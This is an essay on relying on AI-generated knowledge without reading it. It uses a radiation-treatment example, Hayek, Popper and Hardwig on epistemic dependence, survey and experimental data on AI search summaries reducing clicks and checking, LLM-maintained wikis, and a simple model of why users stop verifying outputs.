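# Benefiting from AI-held knowledge without reading it: trust, delegation and undetected error

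## What does it mean to benefit from knowledge without reading it?

People benefit from a great deal of knowledge they do not have. Airline passengers rely on aerodynamics, and householders on the chemistry that makes their water safe, without having studied either. Epistemic dependence means relying, for a belief or a decision, on reasons that someone or something else has and the person relying on them lacks. For most of history, people depended in this way on other people, such as an engineer who had studied aerodynamics or a chemist who had studied the water.

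AI systems now hold the knowledge in many such relations. The best known run on large language models, programs that developers train on huge quantities of text and that produce text or computer code on request. People use them to write software, summarise research, give advice, keep records and work out proofs. AI-held knowledge is the content, true or false, that an AI system produces, stores or applies, whether or not anyone has read it. People read some of it carefully, but a good deal of it reaches them only as a program that runs or a decision that somebody acts on. Whether it is sensible to rely on such results, and how anyone would find out that they were wrong, depends first on what a person has taken in.

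### Consumers and beneficiaries

Suppose researchers publish a clinical study of a common tumour. They report that a lower total dose of radiation controlled the disease as well as the usual dose did and caused fewer burns. All the patients had surgery before radiation, which the researchers state in their methods section but not in their conclusion.

Ruth, who has this tumour, reads the study. Omar, who also has it, asks an AI system for a summary and reads the two paragraphs it returns. Helen reads nothing, but she receives a dose that the hospital's planning software set using a figure an AI system drew from the same study.

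A consumer of knowledge reads or hears the content and forms beliefs from it, as Ruth does with the study. Helen is a beneficiary of knowledge, someone who gets the results of applying it without taking in its content. If the lower dose is right for her, she gains as much from the study as Ruth does, even if she never learns that it exists.

Omar is harder to place because there are two texts. He is a consumer of the summary, since he read it and believes it, but only a beneficiary of the study, which an AI system processed for him. An accurate summary does give him the study's main finding, so he has consumed that much of the study. But the summary leaves out the number of patients, the margins of error, the grounds for thinking that the lower dose explains the result, and the condition about surgery, all of which he would need to judge whether the finding applies to him. Omar has not had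 surgery, and nothing in the two paragraphs he read gives him a reason to think that this matters.

The labels therefore describe a person's relation to a particular piece of content, not a type of person. Everyone benefits from some knowledge they have not consumed. Ruth consumed the study, but she is only a beneficiary of the statistical software behind its figures and of the physics that went into the radiation detectors.

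### Hayek on knowledge that one does not possess

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960, definitive edition 2011), the economist Friedrich Hayek treated benefiting from knowledge one doesn't have as the normal state of civilised life, not a defect in it. He argued that civilisation begins when a person can overcome the limits of his own ignorance by "profiting from knowledge he does not himself possess". As the total stock of knowledge grows, any one mind can absorb a smaller share of it, so each person knows relatively less of what keeps his society running.

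Much of this knowledge is held in what Hayek calls tools, a word he stretches to cover habits, traditions and institutions as well as implements. Once a more efficient tool is available, people use it without knowing why it is better or even what the alternatives were. They do not need to know, because people have already tried different ways of doing things, dropped the ones that failed and kept the ones that succeeded. Hayek grants that this selection is imperfect, and that some habits and institutions outlive their usefulness and become obstacles.

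This account explains well why the passenger can ignore aerodynamics, but it depends on somebody noticing failures. Users can throw away a bad tool without understanding it, as long as they see that it works badly. A radiation dose that is somewhat too high or too low may not look like a failure to anyone in the room.

Hayek also wrote that knowledge "exists only as the knowledge of individuals". Read strictly, that would exclude anything in a computer that no individual has learned. But a page or so later he widens the word to include every adaptation shaped by past experience, including tools, and adds that not all knowledge in this sense belongs to the intellect. Helen's planning software fits this wider sense better than the strict one, which suits a world where every piece of knowledge, however scattered, is known by someone.

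### Popper's unread logarithms

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), Karl Popper calls scientific knowledge "knowledge without a knower". He distinguishes a first world of physical things, a second world of mental states, and a third world of the objective contents of thought, which includes theories, problems, arguments and whatever is in journals and books. Knowledge in the ordinary sense of "I know" belongs to the second world, while scientific knowledge belongs to the third.

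One of his arguments for taking the third world seriously is a pair of thought experiments. In both, all machines and tools are destroyed, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them. If the libraries and the capacity to learn from books survive, civilisation may recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, it will not re-emerge for many millennia. The contrast shows that stored content matters in addition to what people know. It shows less about content that nobody reads, since the survivors have to read the books to benefit from them.

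Popper also imagines a computer that produces and prints a series of books of logarithms, perhaps to fifty decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use. Years pass, and people may never look at many of the figures. Popper maintains that each figure still contains objective knowledge.

Popper is answering the objection that a book is nothing without a reader, only paper with black spots on it until someone understands it. He replies that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have deserted it, and that a nesting box is a real opportunity for birds even if no bird ever moves in. The spots make a book because someone could understand them, and that possibility exists even if no one ever does. He imagines that humanity has died out and that a later civilisation, perhaps from another planet, finds the tables and deciphers them, thereby discovering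 something that was already there.

Popper concedes that a book belongs to the third world only if somebody could, in principle, grasp it, but he does "not admit more."

Under the classical analysis, a person knows something only if it is true and they justifiably believe it, so philosophers who start from that analysis will say that the unread tables are not knowledge. Popper was willing to let them have the word, and said that whether he had a right to use it was of no interest. The claim that content can be right or wrong, useful or useless, before anyone has read it does not depend on calling that content knowledge. This claim seems correct, and the phrase "AI-held knowledge" requires nothing more.

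However, the argument doesn't justify relying on such content. In the same lecture, Popper says that knowledge grows when a problem leads to a tentative theory, critical discussion or experimental tests eliminate errors in the theory, and new problems follow. His unread tables have reached the stage of a tentative theory, but nobody has checked them for errors. If the forty-first decimal of a logarithm is wrong, it will stay wrong in every copy of the book.

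### What is old and what may be new

People have depended on knowledge they haven't read for as long as they have divided labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins by pointing out that much of what people would claim to know about history, science and politics comes from other people's say-so. Navigators and engineers once worked from printed mathematical tables that contained errors, without recomputing them.

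But although no one knew the whole, some person had usually read or made each part. A human computer had worked out the table, and a compositor had set it in type. With AI systems, there may be parts that no person has read.

Martin Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, gives the clearest description of how this can come about. He takes over Popper's idea of knowledge without a knower and applies it to computer code, in particular to code from coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. A program has two readers, he observes: a human being who works out what it means, and a machine that carries it out. Prose has only the human one. (That looks a little too tidy by now, given that the system behind Omar's summary processed a study in plain English.)

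Some of the knowledge in a program was already written down elsewhere, such as a formula from a textbook, but some of it was never in writing before. In one of Monperrus's examples, an agent automating a messaging application runs a short program to create a channel, examines the reply, and then writes code to extract the channel's identifier from replies with the same structure. The agent learned that structure by experiment and stored it in code that works whether or not a person ever reads it.

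Monperrus examined 29,260 records of AI agents at work and found that about four in five of the lines they wrote were knowledge, which he defines as content whose validity a machine can check by running it. About one line in four was a probe, meaning code run to find something out about the world. These figures don't measure how many of the lines a human read, and software that no human reviews raises its own difficulties.

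Machine-made knowledge is not entirely new either. Monperrus cites ATLAS, a library of mathematical routines described in 2001, which times many versions of each routine on the user's own computer and builds itself from the fastest. People have used it for years without asking which versions it selected. The range of choices made by machines seems to have widened since then. ATLAS chose among ways of doing a calculation that mathematicians already understood, whereas an AI system may choose what a patient learns about a study, or which figure from it is used in her treatment.

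Dan Kagan-Kans's essay *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, 2025) describes writers, among them the economist Tyler Cowen, who now write partly for AI systems. Kagan-Kans predicts that most people will hand over their reading to machines with relief. This is one essayist's forecast, but if he is right, most people will be in Omar's position even for texts that people once read for themselves.

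### Being told, relying, trusting, delegating

Philosophers have a well-developed theory of one kind of dependence, which they call testimony. Elizabeth Fricker explains in *Testimony* that the term covers gaining belief or knowledge by understanding and believing other people's reports, spoken or written, in any setting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* gives a simpler definition, that testimony happens whenever one person tells another something.

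Omar's case fits this pattern if an AI system can count as a teller, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a reliable robot testifier is at least conceptually possible. Helen's case does not fit, because nobody has told her anything about the study. If a nurse says that the dose is safe, Helen receives testimony about the dose but still learns nothing about the study's content. Theories about when to believe what one hears therefore apply to consumers, and to beneficiaries only where somebody vouches for the result.

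Reliance requires less than belief. In Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust* sets out, relying on something means planning on its happening, and one can do that while having doubts. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Annette Baier starts from the difference between disappointment and betrayal. An alarm clock that breaks can disappoint its owner but cannot betray her. For Margaret Urban Walker, a person who trusts expects others to act as they should and holds them responsible, while a person who merely relies expects only that they will act in a certain way. Katherine Hawley ties trust to a commitment that the other party has. These accounts suggest a working distinction in which reliance means acting as if a source were right, and trust adds the expectation that the source will answer for being wrong. Helen relies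 on the planning software and trusts the hospital. Omar relies on his summary, and it is not clear whom, if anyone, he could trust for it.

Delegation means handing over a task together with the judgement it needs. Omar left it to the AI system to pick out what mattered in the study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, beyond some threshold, the more one monitors the other party, the less one is trusting it. The same holds for delegation. Someone who checks every choice in a summary against the original has taken back the judgement and most of the work.

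### Where an error can show

A silent error, such as the missing condition about surgery, gives no sign of itself when the output arrives. Omar's two paragraphs are fluent and consistent, and every sentence in them may be true. But because he has the text, he can notice a dose in the wrong units or a claim that contradicts his doctor's, and he can open the study and compare. Consumers can make these checks, though they often make none of them.

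Helen's situation comes out more sharply in a small program that Monperrus wrote to illustrate his argument. Given a depth in water, which takes the place of the patient's body, the program works out how much radiation arrives there from the machine. The program contains a coefficient, μ, for how fast water weakens the beam, which comes from a physics reference table and equals 0.0494 per centimetre. It also contains a measurement: at a depth of 10 cm, 100 units of machine output gave 0.667 gray, the gray being the unit of dose. Put together, the dose in gray at depth *d* for 100 units is

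$$D(d) = 0.667 \times e^{-\mu (d - 10)}$$

A test repeats the measurement and fails if the computed dose is off by 2 per cent or more. Monperrus argues that a real machine's output drifts over time, and that the test detects the drift without a human reader.

Suppose the person or agent who wrote the program miscopied the coefficient as 0.0594. The test measures at 10 cm, where the exponent is zero and the coefficient has no effect, so the test passes. For a tumour 20 cm deep, the program now gives 0.368 gray instead of the correct 0.407. To make up the apparent shortfall, the machine delivers about a tenth more radiation than the doctor prescribed. Monperrus offers the program as a simplified illustration, and real planning systems use detailed tables. A second measurement at another depth would expose the error, as would a person checking that line of code against the reference table.

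A beneficiary, unlike a consumer, doesn't read the text, so she can detect an error only through its results. Helen receives only the dose. If it is wrong, she may develop a burn some weeks later, but patients on the correct dose sometimes get similar burns.

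## Why do people stop reading and checking what AI systems tell them?

Helen never had a text to read. Omar could have opened the study, but he read only the summary. Opening a source takes time and usually changes nothing when an AI system is usually right. That, more than laziness, is probably why people drop one kind of reading after another. Each time, they see less of what the result is based on.

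Omar could learn about his tumour in four ways. If he opens the study, he sees the methods, the numbers and the condition about surgery, whether or not he understands them. If he reads an AI summary, he sees a conclusion and perhaps a few links. If he asks an AI system that keeps notes on all the studies he has collected, he sees an answer based on those notes. Or he can tell an AI agent to find a clinic that offers the lower dose and request an appointment. He then sees a confirmation with a date, and the study has affected what happens to him even though he may not have read anything about it.

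Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn in *Position*, an essay on AI and human thinking, that AI systems may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. A person who did these jobs separately had several chances to notice something odd, such as an old date or a second study that disagreed with the first.

### From opening sources to reading a summary

Google began placing AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search pages in 2024. Before that, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), users decided what to read and whom to trust among the sources Google chose to list.

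*Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google searches, of which 12,593, or 18 per cent, produced an AI summary. Users clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits, although 88 per cent of the summaries cited three or more sources. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of pages with a summary and 16 per cent of pages without one.

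The comparison has a weakness, because Google produced summaries for 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more but only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a long question may want a single fact, while someone who types the name of a shop wants its website, so the two kinds of search might lead to different numbers of clicks even without AI summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and found that the differences remained. But they point out that the data are observational, and they had to run the searches again in April to find out which ones produced a summary.

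Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoid most of these problems with a randomised experiment. They tracked 1,065 American desktop Chrome users for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension left the search pages of 396 people unchanged and removed the AI summaries from the pages of another 374. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them abandoned or bypassed it that their results are only suggestive. Summaries appeared, or would have appeared, in about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. The share of searches without any such click was 72 per cent with the summary and 54 per cent without it. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups behaved alike,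 as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference.

A June 2026 revision of the paper, reported by the trade publication PPC Land, puts the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent instead of 38. Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries drew only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

The summary appeared above all the other results in more than 80 per cent of cases, and in that position it cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. It made no difference to clicks when it appeared lower down. This suggests that many people read whatever comes first and stop when they have an answer, although Google may also place summaries higher for questions that a short answer can settle.

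But people did not read everything before AI summaries arrived. In Pew's data, about two thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, ended with the user searching again or going elsewhere without clicking on any result. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by SparkToro which found that 68 per cent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to an open website. That figure covers all kinds of searches, so it can't show how much of the effect is due to AI. Clicks also overstate how often people read a source, and overstate even more how often they check it.

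### How often people say they check

Most Americans now knowingly read AI summaries in search results. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, six in ten said they did, and about four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

The surveys that ask about verification are weaker evidence, because they come from companies with something to sell. Clear Spark Digital, a marketing firm, surveyed 2,127 US adults in April 2026 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports that 17.4 per cent of AI users in the survey said they always verified what an AI system told them, and about 12 per cent said they rarely or never did. Among daily users, 14 per cent said they always verified. Forty-six per cent said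 they manually checked the sources that AI tools cite.

F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, also asked people how often they checked chatbot answers. It found that 29.9 per cent did so regularly, 34.6 per cent only sometimes, and 35.5 per cent rarely or never. The last figure is about three times Clear Spark Digital's, so neither is strong evidence on its own. In both surveys, only a minority checked regularly.

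Even these answers probably overstate how often people check. Nearly half of the AI users in one survey say they check cited sources, while the people whose browsers Pew recorded opened a cited source in one visit out of a hundred. The first figure counts people and the second counts visits, and a person who checks sources only now and then can honestly claim to check them. Estimating how many errors readers will catch requires the second kind of figure.

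What people count as a check also matters. Of Clear Spark Digital's respondents, 72 per cent used a Google search, which may well return another AI summary, and 41 per cent asked the same AI tool a follow-up question. A check is independent if it does not share the output's sources or its likely mistakes, so asking the same system again is about the least independent check possible. If Omar asked whether the lower dose worked as well, he would probably get the same finding in different words, still without the condition about surgery.

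### Asking notes that a model wrote

A summary gets lost in the chat history, and the AI system answers the next question from scratch. In *LLM Wiki* (April 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed letting the results accumulate in a personal wiki, a set of linked pages on the user's own computer that a large language model (LLM) writes and updates.

The design has three layers. The bottom layer holds the raw sources, such as articles, papers and data files, which the user selects and the model may read but never change. The middle layer is the wiki, which contains summaries, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overall synthesis. The third layer is a rules file, which Karpathy calls the schema. It sets out how the model should organise the pages and what it should do when it adds a source or answers a question. The user and the model revise this file together over time.

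When the user adds a source, the model writes a summary page, updates the index, revises the relevant pages (a single source may affect 10 to 15) and records what it did in a log. When the user asks a question, the model looks up the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. The user can save a good answer to the wiki as a new page. Occasionally, the user asks the model to check the wiki, which Karpathy calls linting, after the programs that scan code for likely mistakes. The model then looks for pages that contradict each other, claims that newer sources have made outdated, pages that nothing links to, and gaps that a web search might fill.

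In Karpathy's setup, the user still reads the wiki. He describes the division of labour as "You read it; the LLM writes it", and says that the user never, or rarely, writes the pages. He adds sources one at a time, reads the summaries, checks the updates and tells the model what to emphasise, with the wiki open on one side of his screen and the model on the other.

But the design does not depend on the user doing any of this. Karpathy mentions that the user could also add many sources at once with less supervision. The wiki will look just as orderly if nobody has read it. He recommends having a model do the work because people abandon wikis when the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, and a model can revise fifteen files in one pass without getting bored. At that speed, the model can easily write more than the user will read.

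The consistency checks catch only some errors. Suppose Omar had such a wiki and the model left the condition about surgery out of its summary of the study. No other page would contradict the summary, and no newer source would have superseded it. The routine Karpathy lists compares pages with one another but does not check each page against its raw source. A user could add that step to the rules file, but the model would then have to process the sources again.

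People who have built such wikis raise related worries in the comments under Karpathy's text. One asks how to preserve nuance as the model rewrites its pages, and how to keep hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes invent, from being accepted as true after several updates. Another has the model grade the contradictions it finds and adds nothing more until a human has resolved any serious ones. This user accepts that a contradiction between two old pages can survive until the next full sweep, because comparing every page with every other would cost too much. A third keeps about 7,500 notes on a network of computers, where scripts update them on timers, and probably nobody reads them all.

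The technology journalist Casey Newton describes in *An LLM wiki changed how I work* how he started a wiki from the full archive of his newsletter. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script sorts them into the right pages. After little more than a month he had over 1,440 pages, one of them more than 12,000 words long. When he prepares to write or speak about a complicated story, he rereads the wiki's page on it and opens the original sources to make sure he won't repeat a hallucination. He evidently doesn't do this for the other pages. He checks where a mistake would embarrass him in public, which seems a sensible use of limited time.

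### Letting an agent act on the notes

The wiki's reader can be an AI agent instead of a person. Nous Research's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki* is a ready-made set of instructions that an AI agent follows in several situations, including when its user asks a question and a wiki already exists. The agent looks up the pages, and the user sees its answer. If the agent also has permission to send messages, change files or make purchases, the user may see only that the task is done.

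Programmers were early to stop reading what AI systems gave them. In a February 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy described a way of building software that he called vibe coding. He accepted every change the model proposed, no longer read the changes, and pasted any error message back in until it went away. He recommended this for throwaway weekend projects, and a month later he said he rarely went that far and usually still looked at the code.

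In the pure form, though, he saw only whether the program ran and what errors it reported. Omar would see even less after his agent requested the appointment, because a booking system gives no error message when a treatment is unsuitable for the patient.

### When checking stops paying

A simple calculation shows why people who act sensibly may check less and less. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking, all in the same units of money or effort. Suppose also that catching an error avoids the whole loss. Then checking pays if

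$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* = 0.8, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2. If one output in 20 is wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. This is more than *c*, so the user checks. The check misses a fifth of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 per output. Adding *c* brings the total to 3.

Now the developer improves the system until one output in 60 is wrong. A check would save only 1.33 and still costs 2, so the user stops checking. Every error gets through, and the expected loss from missed errors rises to 100/60, or 1.67. The user is still better off, because the total cost has fallen from 3 to 1.67. Continuing to check would have cost 2.33 in all.

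| Outputs with an error | Does the user check? | Cost of checking | Expected loss from missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Yes | 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 in 60 | No | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 100 | No | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 200 | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So a more accurate system can leave more undetected harm. In this example, the user stops checking when the error rate falls below *c*/(*dL*), or 1 in 40. At that point, the expected loss from missed errors jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 per output. The increase exactly equals the cost of the check that the user gives up, here 2, however good the check was. The loss doesn't fall below its starting level, when one output in 20 was wrong and the user checked, until fewer than one output in 100 is wrong.

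The user in the example still gains from the improvement, and with enough further improvement the undetected harm shrinks as well, so this is not an argument against making systems more accurate. But the calculation leaves out, among other things, the effect on other people. Suppose 6,000 users each receive one output. At an error rate of 1 in 20 there are 300 errors, and the users catch 240 of them. Those 240 users can tell the developer, the author of the source or one another that something is wrong. At 1 in 60 there are 100 errors, but nobody is checking, so nobody has anything to report until the losses arrive. No single user had a reason to count those reports as a benefit, since they mostly helped others.

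People may also check the sources less. Someone who opens a web page can notice a mistake and report it to whoever runs the site, or on Wikipedia correct it themselves. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses Wikipedia to estimate how Google's summaries affect visits to the sites they draw on. It does not find the rise in engagement on Wikipedia that other researchers measured on Reddit. It is unknown how many corrections a site loses when it loses visitors, but the number might be small because most visitors never correct anything.

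The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who decides whether to check. Suppose a clerk copies figures from an AI system into a hospital's records, and an error would do 100 units of harm to the patients, of which only 30 would come back to the clerk. At an error rate of 1 in 20, checking saves the clerk 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 units, which is less than the effort it takes, even though it would save everybody together 4. A careful clerk may check anyway, out of conscience or because the hospital demands it, but still has an incentive not to.

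Finally, the rule assumes that users know the error rate. In practice they guess it from the errors they have noticed, and they are unlikely to notice a silent error without checking. If an update raised the error rate from 1 in 60 back to 1 in 20, checking would be worthwhile again, but a user who had stopped checking would have little way of finding out.

Newton behaves roughly like the user in the example, since he checks where the loss from an error would be largest. Daily AI users are less likely to check constantly, which also fits the rule if they have found the tools reliable, but it fits habit equally well. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5 per cent of people said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9 per cent regularly did it. The company attributes the gap to something closer to habit: automation bias, the tendency to become less watchful when a machine's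 output looks fluent and confident. Experiments show that people accept wrong answers even when they could have caught them, which also suggests that they are not simply calculating whether to check. Incentive and habit both lead people to check less here, and none of these surveys can separate their effects.

### What people gain by not reading

The most obvious benefit is saving time. Newton says skimming AI summaries of podcasts has saved him many hours over the past year, and that his wiki saved him much more during one complicated news story. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30 per cent of US adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and a similar share said chatbots helped keep them informed. Only 5 per cent said chatbots hurt their productivity.

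These are people's own impressions, and the one relevant experiment is less encouraging. When Agarwal and Sen removed the summaries from some people's search pages, those people found searching just as easy and the results just as good as people who kept the summaries did. More than 95 per cent of participants in the two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. So for ordinary searches the summaries may save less effort than one would think. We can't conclude much from this about harder tasks, such as getting through a hundred clinical studies, where the saving is plainly much larger.

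The case is stronger for knowledge that people could never have read themselves. A study may be in a language they don't know or use statistics they never learned, or there may simply be too many studies. Without a summary, they would learn nothing from this work. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, the economist Nikos Askitas (2025) argues that language models have made ideas much easier to find and trace. He also asks why anyone should write a paper if people read only its summary. One answer, in the spirit of Hayek, is that a paper that helps thousands of people through summaries may well do more good than one that forty specialists read closely.

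The checking rule has to change for these readers, because they can't check and *d* is close to zero. They can expect to gain from using the output only if its benefit is greater than *p* × *L*, the expected loss from using it unchecked. If the output is worth 10 to them, an error would mean a loss of 100 and one output in 60 is wrong, they can expect a net gain of more than 8. If an error would mean a loss of 1,000, they should expect to lose more than they gain.

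People can often choose which of these situations they are in. Without the summary, Omar would have learned nothing from the study, because he would hardly have got past its methods section. If he takes the two paragraphs to his doctor and asks whether the lower dose might suit him, a mistake wastes a few minutes of conversation, and the doctor is likely to know that it matters whether a patient has had surgery. If he lets an agent arrange the treatment based on the same two paragraphs, they are just as likely to be wrong, but a mistake could harm his health.

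## Is it reasonable to rely on an expert, or an AI system, that one cannot check?

Omar cannot check what his doctor tells him either. If she says that the lower dose suits only patients who have had surgery, he has no data on the tumour to test this with, and he wouldn't know how to analyse such data anyway. Most people would still think it sensible for him to believe her. Philosophers have explained why in some detail, and much of their explanation also applies to AI systems. One condition, that somebody must have the evidence in the end, is harder to apply to them.

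### Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by noting that he believes many things without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. His argument involves an expert, A, a layperson, B, and a claim, *p*, and runs as follows.

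1. A has evidence for *p*, because A has carried out the inquiry that *p* calls for.
2. B has not carried out this inquiry and may never be able to. B cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it.
3. B nevertheless has good reasons to believe that A has carried out the inquiry, and so that A has good reasons to believe *p*.
4. B is therefore rational in believing *p*.

The step from 3 to 4 is the controversial one. Hardwig defends it by arguing that if B were irrational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational too, because people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. It would also follow that the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

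Hardwig calls it a "romantic ideal" for B to read up on the subject and decide for himself. B might become independent of some experts, but if he tried it with all of them he would end up with crude and untested beliefs, which are less rational than the ones he could have taken from experts. B may raise objections, but only someone with A's expertise can judge whether they are any good, and B may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to him. A patient should not diagnose himself after reading a little about his illness. He can ask other doctors about his doctor, but then he depends on them as well.

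B may refuse to defer if he has reason to think that A is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to A's peers, who can test A's arguments directly. If the best experts disagree, B should suspend belief or admit that whatever he ends up believing has no rational basis.

B may believe A because C vouches for A, but the chain must end with someone who has evidence for the claim, since passing it on through more people doesn't make it better founded.

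Hardwig's main example, a physics paper with 99 authors, shows that the end of the chain can be complicated. The paper reports how often a beam of photons produced short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent about as long making and improving the equipment. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, ran the results through computers and isolated 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might call for.

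When the evidence for a claim is spread over many people, Hardwig sees two ways to describe who knows it. Either a person can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He thinks the second may be easier to accept, but leaves the choice to the reader.

### Whether the layperson has evidence

Hardwig holds that B's reasons for trusting A, the expert, show only that A knows what she is talking about. They are not evidence for *p*, and finding out about A's evidence does not strengthen B's case for *p*. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it. He holds that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe *p* is evidence for *p*.

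Moretti, building on Almassi, explains in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* that the thesis also creates a problem within Hardwig's own theory. Experts constantly rely on other experts. Omar's doctor may have learned about the lower dose from a specialist, who learned about it from a colleague. If being told something by an expert provides no evidence for it, the specialist has no evidence to pass on, and the doctor is wrong to believe that she has any. Yet in Hardwig's theory, that belief is what made it rational to defer to the specialist.

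Moretti adds an argument from probability. Let *E* be the fact that an expert has asserted *p*, and *K* the claim that the expert has evidence strong enough to support believing *p*. Hearing *E* makes *K* more probable for a layperson, and *K* makes *p* more probable. In general this is not enough to show that *E* makes *p* more probable, since support does not always pass along a chain in this way. It does pass along if, once the layperson knows whether *K* is true, learning *E* would not lower the probability of *p*:

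$$\Pr(p \mid E \wedge K) \ge \Pr(p \mid K) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(p \mid E \wedge \neg K) \ge \Pr(p \mid \neg K)$$

This normally holds in the natural sciences, where an expert's assertion doesn't make a claim any less true. Suppose Omar thinks that *p* is 95 per cent likely if his doctor has strong evidence for it and 40 per cent likely if she doesn't, and that hearing her assert *p* changes neither figure. Before she speaks, he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has strong evidence, which makes *p* 51 per cent likely. Her assertion raises that chance to 90 per cent, and the probability of *p* to just under 90 per cent. It seems perverse to deny that he has gained evidence for *p*.

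Moretti suggests that Hardwig could reply that he meant evidence for the community as a whole. Moretti thinks this narrower thesis would not remove the tension in Hardwig's theory, but it has some merit. If a million people read an AI summary of the tumour study, each of them may gain some evidence about radiation, but the community as a whole will have no more evidence than before.

### Goldman's five tests

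Hardwig describes a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that this suggests laypeople could not be justified in trusting any particular expert. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may have other grounds for thinking those reasons are good. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. A person can try to use the same five kinds of evidence to judge an AI system.

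Arguments can help a novice in two ways. Sometimes he can judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion. More often he can't, but he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give one without being experts. Language models give such replies to almost any question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect accuracy. So how an AI system argues is very weak evidence of what it knows, though a step in its argument that the reader can check himself is still useful evidence for the conclusion. Omar cannot assess the statistics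 in the study, but if the summary sends him to the right sentence in the methods section, he can see that all the patients had surgery.

The agreement of other experts is worth less than it looks. A guru's followers all share his opinion, and a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them. Goldman shows that once the novice has heard expert X assert a hypothesis *H*, the agreement of expert Y adds support only if

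$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ asserts } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ asserts } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

That is, Y must be more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong. Someone who always follows X adds nothing, and neither does someone who follows X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X is right. A specialist who has worked through the data independently can pass this test. A second AI system often does badly on it, since systems trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

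In Goldman's view, credentials are also a form of agreement, because they show that established experts found the candidate competent. A patient can infer a lot from a medical degree about abilities that nobody examined, because people who have the tested abilities tend to have the others too. AI systems are more uneven. Karnatak and colleagues describe how they can do impressively on one task and fail unexpectedly on a similar one, so a model that passes a medical examination may still overlook a condition that any medical student would mention. A certificate for an AI system is more useful when it covers the exact task, such as reading one type of scan, and the version that the hospital is using.

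To show the influence of interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect, but the company that decides how to train it also earns money from selling it. People can still use this test if they apply it to the company. Omar can easily find out who runs his AI system, but he will find it much harder to tell whether the company's interests affected the two paragraphs he read.

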